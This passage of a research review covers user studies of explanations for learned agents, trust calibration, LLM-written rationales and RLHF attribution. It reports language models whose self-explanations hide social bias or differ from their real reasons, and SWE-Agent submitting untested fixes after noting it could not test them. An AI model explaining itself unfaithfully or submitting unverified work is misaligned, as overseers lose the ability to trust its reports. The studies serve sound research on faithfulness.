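With the chart of expected rewards, people did well on only one goal. They recognised the agent trained to lose a life 50.5% of the time, and the other three agents about 30% of the time on average. This agent was the only one with negative rewards, so anyone who noticed that the chart went below zero could pick the right answer from that alone. Perhaps more surprisingly, about half the answers for this agent were still wrong.

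An expert could in principle have identified the other goals too. The agent that tries to survive expects about the same small reward at every step, the agent that eats dots expects frequent separate rewards, and the agent that pursues pills and ghosts expects rare ones. The chart contained much of the information needed, but people had to know how each goal translated into rewards.

The sentence about the next action also did well on one goal, with people recognising the surviving agent 46.5% of the time. But they chose survival in 144 of the 400 answers, compared with 59 for pills and ghosts. If they had chosen survival that often without learning anything from the sentences, they would have been right about 36% of the time for the surviving agent. So roughly half of the improvement over 25% could come from a preference for that answer. Towers and colleagues suspect that people expected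 an agent to have a sensible goal, which would be a serious bias in someone looking for faults.

Saliency maps led people to particular wrong answers. For every goal, the most popular answer was incorrect:

| Real goal | Most popular answer |
|---|---|
| Eat dots | Eat energy pills and ghosts |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | Survive |
| Survive | Eat energy pills and ghosts |
| Lose a life | Eat dots |

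A map can show that a ghost mattered to the agent's choice, but the viewer has to infer whether the agent was avoiding the ghost, hunting it or trying to be caught. The researchers argue that a map works only if people and the network agree about which features matter for which goal. If they disagree, people will make the same mistake repeatedly. The overall accuracy of 22.5% could be chance, which would give 25%, but if an engineer asked several colleagues to read the same map, they might agree on the wrong goal.

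### Confident and wrong

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer, from very unconfident to very confident. After finishing with each kind of explanation, they rated from 1 to 5 how well it had helped them understand the agent's goal.

| Explanation | Answers rated confident or very confident | Correct among those | Average rating for understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
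| Expected rewards | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

Across all four explanations, people were confident or very confident in 54% of their answers, and 38% of those were right. A word like "confident" doesn't correspond to an exact probability, so the size of the overconfidence is unclear. Still, confident answers should be right more often than guesses, and with saliency maps they were not. With the next-action sentence, people were right in only 21% of the 48 answers they were *very* confident in.

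Confidence was a better guide to accuracy when people used clips. Their confident answers were right 57% of the time and their unconfident ones 38%. People who use clips therefore seem to have some idea of when to look again.

The ratings for understanding matched accuracy poorly. People rated the next-action sentence almost as highly as the clip, although the clip led to nearly twice as many correct answers. They rated the chart of expected rewards lowest, although it came second in accuracy. The question asked about the agent's goal, not the explanation, so the clarity of a sentence like "move left" doesn't justify its high rating. Perhaps people mistook an easy explanation for an informative one. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) describes a related bias, the *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which people believe they understand a system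 in more detail than they do.

The clip ranked first in both the ratings and the accuracy scores, so a researcher could have used the ratings to choose the best of the four explanations. However, the ratings put the other three in the wrong order.

Some of the low accuracy may be due to the study rather than the explanations. Several participants said the task or the explanations confused them, and the researchers did not check participants' attention later in the survey. The agents also sometimes made moves that did not suit their goals. If an agent trained to eat dots moves away from them, an accurate explanation of that move may point to another goal. A participant who sensibly inferred that other goal would then be marked wrong.

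### Explanations with nothing in them

If people can't tell how much an explanation has taught them, they may be just as satisfied with one that teaches them nothing. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, tested this with chess puzzles. A computer assistant recommended moves during ten practice puzzles, and then participants solved up to five test puzzles on their own. One group received no explanations, another received empty ones, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third received explanations they could use later, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn".

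The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves, and participants were learning chess tactics, not how an agent decides. The study therefore provides no direct evidence about explaining learned agents, but it does test whether satisfaction ratings differ between useful and empty explanations.

The score for a puzzle was 1/√(moves × seconds), so two moves in 30 seconds would earn 0.129.

| Explanations | Average practice score | Average test score |
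|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Empty | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Useful | 0.126 | 0.129 |

People who had received useful explanations did significantly better on the test than those who had received empty ones (p = 0.024). But the groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the practice (p = 0.504) or the assistant (p = 0.851), or in how well they thought the assistant explained its moves (p = 0.213). With about 30 people in each group, the study could have missed a small difference, but the group that received useful explanations did not give higher ratings.

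Shymanski and colleagues expected people to prefer any explanation to none. But neither empty nor useful explanations were more satisfying than no explanation, and neither led to significantly better test scores. The result is therefore narrower than the paper's argument that it is too easy for an explanation to do better than none. The researchers suggest that the explanations may have annoyed people, because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared.

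During practice, while the assistant was still recommending moves, people who received empty explanations did significantly better than those who received none. The average score of the empty-explanation group then fell by 21% once they were on their own. Measuring performance only while people had help would have made the empty explanations seem effective.

### Better answers, similar ratings

Ratings can also fail to reflect a real improvement in understanding a learned policy. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng summarised the behaviour of several agents that each act on their own observations. Their summary listed which agents do which tasks together and which tasks must come first. The baseline showed a separate chart for each agent, with that agent's most likely sequence of tasks highlighted.

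Showing each agent's behaviour in a separate chart can mislead. Suppose two rescue robots have to deal with a fire and a victim. In 40% of runs, robot 1 starts with the fire and robot 2 with the victim. In 35% they do the reverse, and in 25% both start with the fire. Robot 1 then starts with the fire in 65% of runs and robot 2 in 60%, so their charts would show both robots starting with the fire, although this is the least common of the three plans.

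Twenty people used both kinds of summary and answered six questions with each. They got 4.25 right on average with the new summaries and 3.1 with the baseline, a significant difference. But of seven ratings, including understanding, satisfaction and trustworthiness, only completeness was significantly higher with the new summaries (p ≤ 0.04). With seven comparisons, one such result could easily be due to chance. Participants gave the ratings after learning how accurate they had been, but still did not say they understood the agents significantly better.

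A second study by Boggess and colleagues had a different result. Twenty-one people received answers to questions such as when certain robots would do a task. The new answers mentioned tasks that *might* have to come first, while the baseline listed only definite requirements. Accuracy and all seven ratings rose significantly with the new answers. Accuracy rose by more than two standard deviations for each type of question, compared with about one in the summary study. Ratings may reflect large improvements but not moderate ones, although two small studies are not enough to establish this.

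### Trust and justified trust

More trust in an AI system is an improvement only if the system deserves it, but many researchers treat increased trust as a sign that explanations work. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable an AI system is and how much people trust it.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* describes a study in which seventy people watched an agent try to make coffee in a simulated kitchen. The researchers had deliberately trained the agent so narrowly that it could not cope with a changed kitchen. Some participants also saw images of what the kitchen should have looked like for the agent to act correctly. They identified the cause of the problem 65% of the time, compared with 27% for the other participants and about 6% expected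 from guessing. They also reported significantly more trust (p ≈ 0.034), even though the agent failed or struggled in all four scenarios.

The improvement in diagnosis is impressive, but the increase in trust may not be good news. Participants had only seen the agent do badly, so those who understood it better had no obvious reason to rely on it more. However, one of the trust questions asked whether they were wary of "the tool", and some may have taken this to mean the error reports with the extra images, which they had good reason to trust. Their answers don't establish which they meant.

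*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) defines trust as *warranted* if it results from the system's trustworthiness, so that changing how trustworthy the system is would change how much people trust it. Distrust can be warranted in the same way. If an operator's trust in a lander stays the same after someone swaps in a worse one, that trust is not warranted, even if the original lander was excellent.

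*X-ToM* (2019) measures the idea with two quantities. Roughly, *justified positive trust* is the share of a system's successes that a person expects to be successes, and *justified negative trust* is the share of its failures that they expect to be failures. Suppose a lander lands safely in six kinds of weather and crashes in four others. An operator expects it to land safely in eight, including all six in which it does. The operator's justified positive trust is 6/6 = 1, and their justified negative trust is 2/4 = 0.5. Both numbers are needed because someone who expected the lander to land safely in all ten would also score 1 on the first, but 0 on the second.

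A trust questionnaire can favour the wrong explanation. In this invented example, the lander would crash on half of its flights, and operators decide before each flight whether to leave it in control:

| Explanation | In control on flights it would land | In control on flights it would crash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| B | 80% | 20% | 50% |

Explanation A makes people trust the lander more whether or not it is about to crash. Explanation B helps them tell whether it is about to crash. If people's answers to a general question about trust reflected their average trust across both situations, A would seem very successful and B would seem to have no effect.

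To test whether people's trust is justified, a study therefore needs cases in which the agent succeeds and cases in which it fails, a separate judgement from each person about each case, and a comparison group that does not see the explanation. The earlier test of critical states on two driving policies met some of these requirements, because it checked whether people took control more often from the worse policy. According to *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), much research still measures trust with one overall rating. Zhang and colleagues, for example, reported average trust ratings above 4 out of 5 for CausalXRL's local graphs, but did not check whether the experts trusted the graphs less when the graphs were wrong.

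Such a study should also record what people do. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from *reliance*, a decision or action that takes the system's advice into account. The two need not change together. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) describes three ways feedback about an AI system can fail: people may not change their stated beliefs, may change them too little, or may change them but still rely on the system as before. Researchers would miss the third failure if they used only a questionnaire, and they could not tell which of the three had happened from decisions alone.

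Some explanations lack the information needed for justified trust. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) found that a popular kind of local explanation had no noticeable effect on whether people trusted the right predictions. It argues that only explanations that change with the system's uncertainty about a prediction can help people do this. Reward bars could fail to reflect that uncertainty, because a lander that has not learned that falling fast is dangerous would show reassuring bars while it fell fast.

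## Explanations written by language models, and explanations of language models

Reward bars and causal graphs take some effort to read, but almost anyone can follow a sentence like "I slowed down because I was falling too fast". A language model can write such a sentence for any action of any agent. The sentence may be a *rationalisation*, a plausible account produced without access to what drove the action. A rationalisation can be true by luck, but a faithful explanation depends on the actual reason for the action. If the lander had slowed down because of its warning lamp and not its speed, a faithful explanation would have been different.

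### Reasons a player might have given

In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) set out to make agents rationalise their moves by giving the reasons a person would have given for the same moves. They observe that people sometimes can't say how they reached a decision and make up a plausible reason when pressed, and that listeners still accept such reasons as some insight into the speaker.

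Researchers recorded 12 people thinking aloud while playing Frogger, which produced 225 pairs of actions and spoken reasons. They turned these into a grammar, a set of rules that generates similar sentences for each situation, so that they would have correct answers to test against. They then trained a translation network on the grammar's sentences. The network received the move and the board before and after it, but none of the agent's Q-values. Between 69% and 80% of its sentences for new situations matched the correct rule, compared with 17% to 20% for always using the most common rule.

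Those figures measure whether a sentence suits the situation. Two frogs that wait in the same traffic for different reasons would get the same sentence, just as the lander that used its speed and the lander that used its lamp got the same causal graph.

The researchers then showed 53 people three robots that behaved identically. One gave rationalisations, one announced its moves and one displayed numbers. People were significantly more satisfied with the rationalising robot than with either of the others, and one participant felt able to get into its mind.

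In a follow-up, *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) trained a network directly on players' explanations, which they collected by pausing the game after every move. They switched to the term "rationale", partly because "rationalisation" can suggest making excuses. One version of the network received only the 7 × 7 squares around the frog, which was enough for an agent to play well. Another received the whole board and produced more detailed rationales, which people preferred where the context allowed. But if the agent receives only the nearby squares, the second version's rationales can mention a log that the agent could not have taken into account.

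### What the language model is given

Current language models can explain an agent without special training, but they can only rationalise unless their input contains evidence about the agent's decisions. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* tested this with simulated rescue robots. Some robots cleared rubble as soon as they found it, and others explored every room first. The robots followed hand-written rules, so the researchers knew the true strategy. They checked by hand how often GPT-4 named the right strategy in situations where both kinds of robot would make the same move, calculating each rate from 20 explanations.

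| What GPT-4 received about the robot's behaviour | Robots that clear rubble first | Robots that explore first |
|---|---|---|
| The checks that led to the action, from a decision tree | 90% | 90% |
| Examples of states and actions | 60% | 0% |
| Nothing | 70% | 0% |

GPT-4 assumed that a rescue robot would perform rescues. Its correct answers in the bottom row are therefore weak evidence about the robots' behaviour, since it gave the same reason when that reason was false. The decision tree corrected the assumption, but the tree is only a copy of the policy, and GPT-4 still identified the exploring robot's specific goal only 35% of the time.

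The 29 people in the accompanying study could not reliably detect such false statements. Their odds of correctly predicting the robot's next action were 14 times as high with explanations based on the tree as with those based on examples, yet they showed no significant preference between the two. Some liked an explanation that they knew didn't fit the robot's strategy, because it could have been true of a different robot.

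*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to summarise the whole policies of agents that moved around small grids with obstacles such as locked doors and lava. For each agent, a program described 50 episodes in words, listing what the agent saw, what it did and how much reward it had earned. Six graduate students who worked on reinforcement learning watched about two minutes of video per agent and wrote their own summaries. They then judged the model's claims, giving half a mark for a partial match. The claims received 82% of the available marks and covered 81% of the students' own points.

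The explanations lost almost a fifth of the marks, which is not a small error rate, although the researchers consider false claims rare. Some of the rejected claims may have been true of episodes that the students did not see. No video could settle others. For example, all three students who judged one agent rejected the claim that it frequently checks for walls, but that claim is about how the agent processes what it sees.

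In a study of 192 people, about three quarters preferred the written summaries to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, but the summaries did not make participants significantly better at picking out the matching agent. For a short-sighted agent, the summaries significantly increased people's confidence but not their accuracy. One participant said the text explained why the agent turned at odd moments. The model had only a record of the turns, so it must have inferred any such reason.

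*TalkToAgent* instead gives the language model measurements of the policy. The reinforcement-learning agent it explains controls two pumps that feed four connected water tanks. One language model chooses an explanation tool, such as SHAP or a decomposition of the expected reward, and another describes the resulting chart using background information about the tanks. GPT-4.1 chose the right tool for up to 97.5% of 90 test questions.

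Users can also ask what a more "conservative" agent would do. The program then moves each pump's voltage only part of the way towards the agent's choice at every step. If the agent raises the voltage from 2 to 4 volts and keeps it there, a setting of 0.3 gives 2.6 volts at the first step and 3.02 at the second. The researchers checked the written explanations only by reading examples, so there is no measured error rate, though an engineer can compare each sentence with its chart.

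### Testing the explainer

In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross and Spieker (2026) measured errors exactly by using tasks small enough for a program to solve completely. They asked language models which action was best or worst in a state, which of two states was safer, and whether the goal was still reachable. Across seven tasks, Qwen3.5 passed 85% of the tests, Gemma 4 31B passed 70%, and the small Gemma 3 1B passed 43%, which was worse than answering at random (51%). Even Qwen3.5 passed only 59% on a scheduling task, where random answers scored 53%.

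The researchers argue that a model that fails these tests can't faithfully explain any policy in the task. That is slightly too strong, because someone who doesn't know the best action could still correctly report that a lander fires whenever its lamp is on. Passing the tests isn't enough either, because the questions are about the task rather than what the policy responds to.

*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) checks explanations more directly, by extracting rules from the text and testing whether they are correct. An evaluator can compare a rule such as "fire when falling faster than 2 metres per second" with what the policy does, preferably in states where the speed and the lamp give conflicting signals.

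### When the agent is a language model

*Translate Policy to Language* (2025) trains a language model to explain both conventional agents and other language models. It hides the decision from the explainer so that the explanation can't just restate it. The two kinds of agent have the same basic structure because a language model can serve as the policy and choose actions in response to feedback, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes.

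A common source of that feedback is human preference. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and a *reward model* learns to give the preferred one a higher score. The difference between the scores determines the predicted probability that a person would prefer the first response:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Scores of 2 and 1, for instance, give a probability of 73%. The language model is then trained to get high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

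Reward bars do not transfer easily to such a model, partly because it is less clear which actions to compare. The lander has four actions, so a user can compare the chosen action with each of the other three. A language model picks one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a vocabulary of many thousands, and an agent that repairs software also issues commands to its tools. The foil for a question about why it gave an answer could be a different word, claim or command, or a refusal. Comparing single tokens may be pointless, since "The" and "A" can begin the same answer.

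Many training methods also learn no Q-function, so there are no Q-values to split. PPO, a widely used method, usually learns one estimate of future reward for the text so far, not a separate estimate for each possible continuation. ReMax learns neither kind of estimate and compares a response's score with the score of the model's most likely response. An engineer could estimate Q-values for two alternative next sentences by letting the model finish the answer a hundred times after each one and averaging the scores. This would show the likely consequences of each sentence but not how the model chose, because the model never calculated those averages, whereas a drQ agent chooses by adding up its component values.

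Some reward models score several attributes, such as accuracy and politeness. These scores resemble reward components, but they apply to a finished answer. Suppose a model is about to state a drug dose from memory, with an 80% chance of being right, and the accuracy score is 10 for a right dose and 0 for a wrong one. The expected accuracy score before the model answers is 8, but the finished answer scores 10 or 0. A score of 10 would not show that the model had risked giving a wrong dose. The reward model is also not normally used after training, so its scores are better evidence of what training encouraged than of what influenced the model's choice of answer.

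### Asking the model itself

A language model can also answer questions about its own behaviour, but its answer may be another rationalisation. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) compares the concepts that a model's explanation implies influenced its answer with the concepts that actually did. To identify the concepts that did, the method uses another language model to change one concept in the question, then estimates the effect on the answer. Some explanations hid the influence of social bias.

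*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes a moral dilemma about pedestrians in which GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but swerved when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders. The paper also found that explanations from every model tested helped other models predict that model's behaviour. These results are compatible, because explanations can be informative on average and still be badly wrong about a particular decision.

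*Self-CTRL* (2026) trains a model by scoring its explanations on how well they let an outsider predict its behaviour. Cheah, Siegel and Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, reward models for disclosing what affected their answers. One model trained to disclose the effect of randomly inserted words also became somewhat better at disclosing the effect of a user's stated opinion. Training it to disclose the effect of opinions did not improve its disclosure of inserted words, and a second model showed no such transfer. A model may therefore learn to disclose one kind of influence while still leaving out others.

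### Tracing a bad answer to human preferences

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, look for the reasons in the training data instead. Their method explains a bad response by finding the human comparisons that led the reward model to score it highly. It uses the reward model's *features*, the list of numbers from which its last layer calculates a score:

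1. For every training comparison, subtract the features of the rejected response from those of the preferred one.
2. Rank the comparisons by how close these differences are to the features of the bad response.
3. Add comparisons, nearest first, until some weighted average of their differences equals the bad response's features. If no average can match them exactly, aim for the closest point that one can reach.

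Suppose the bad response has the features (3, 1), and two comparisons have the differences (4, 0) and (0, 4). Three quarters of the first difference plus one quarter of the second gives (3, 1), so the bad response is attributed mostly to the first comparison.

The researchers first adjust the reward model to make it less likely to reproduce the identified preferences. They then use the new scores to retrain the language model on the prompts that had bad responses, and penalise changes in its responses to the prompts that had good ones. Deleting the comparisons and starting again would take more resources and could remove preferences that help elsewhere.

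They used 500 prompts per task to find and correct bad responses, then tested the models on other prompts. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each model's response to the same model's response before reinforcement learning.

| Task and model | PPO | PPO, corrected | ReMax | ReMax, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, OPT 1.3B | 68.0% | 78.5% | 66.9% | 76.1% |
| Dialogue, Pythia 2.8B | 67.5% | 76.5% | 66.8% | 80.1% |
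| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 70.4% | 79.2% | 71.2% | 80.4% |
| Summaries, Llama 2 7B | 68.4% | 72.5% | 67.9% | 78.1% |

On the prompts that had bad responses, GPT-4 preferred the corrected model to the uncorrected one 73% to 81% of the time. Liu and colleagues take this as proof that the explanations are accurate. The result is good evidence that the whole procedure improves these small models, but the extra training on problem prompts could account for some of the gain. Unlearning the same number of randomly chosen comparisons would show how much of the gain depends on finding the right ones. Nautiyal's attempt to trace a learned behaviour to its training examples showed why such controls matter.

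One theoretical problem is that Liu and colleagues assume that a response the model gives must have a high reward, but the penalty for departing from the original model can preserve its bad answers. Suppose the original model gives a bad answer 90% of the time and a good one 10% of the time, with rewards of 1 and 2. If training reaches its optimum, each answer's probability is proportional to its original probability times e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, the model still gives the bad answer 77% of the time, although the reward model prefers the good one. The bad answer is then caused by the original model, not by any human comparison.

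The other problem is that the blame depends on an arbitrary starting point. Adding (−2, 2) to the features of every response does not change the differences between responses, so the reward model predicts the same preferences and training reinforces the same behaviour. But the bad response now has the features (1, 3), and the second comparison gets three quarters of the blame.

### A codebook for what agents do

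When an agent works for hours, an engineer may first need to know what happened. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) developed a codebook for this, Act·ONOMY, in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*. It has 10 broad actions, such as planning, executing and reflecting, divided into 46 narrower ones and 120 detailed categories. Six researchers built it from 565 descriptions of behaviour in 20 papers about agents.

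Two human coders then independently labelled 20 new sentences. Their agreement was 0.87 for the broad actions and 0.72 for the narrower ones, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A language model's agreement with the main human coder was 0.74 for the broad actions and 0.71 for the narrower ones. These sentences came from papers, which are tidier than the records of real agents.

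A program uses a codebook to label passages in an agent's written thoughts and commands. It was applied to 100 runs each of two software-repair agents, SWE-Agent and HyperAgent. Executing made up 29.5% of the labels for SWE-Agent and 17.3% for HyperAgent, while reasoning made up 15.7% for SWE-Agent and 24.0% for HyperAgent. The success rate would not show this difference in how the agents work.

The labels also pointed to a possible bad habit. In one failed run, SWE-Agent wrote that its changes had been applied and that testing them would be wise, noted that it could not run a server, and submitted its work anyway. The agent recognised such a limit and then submitted in 4 of 16 failed runs and 1 of 16 successful ones. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in three, so the link with failure is unproven. Gao and colleagues say that using the detailed labels for diagnosis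 needs further validation.

Description has several advantages over explanation. Nobody has to choose a decision or a foil beforehand, so it can reveal habits that no one thought to ask about. Anyone can check a label against the passage it refers to without access to the model's workings. Engineers can also count how often a label occurs across thousands of runs, for instance to see whether a new version submits untested work less often.

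A label doesn't identify the cause of an agent's behaviour, even when it includes the agent's own stated reason. SWE-Agent wrote that it was submitting because it couldn't run a server, but that reason may be a rationalisation. An engineer could check by giving it a working server and seeing whether it runs the test.
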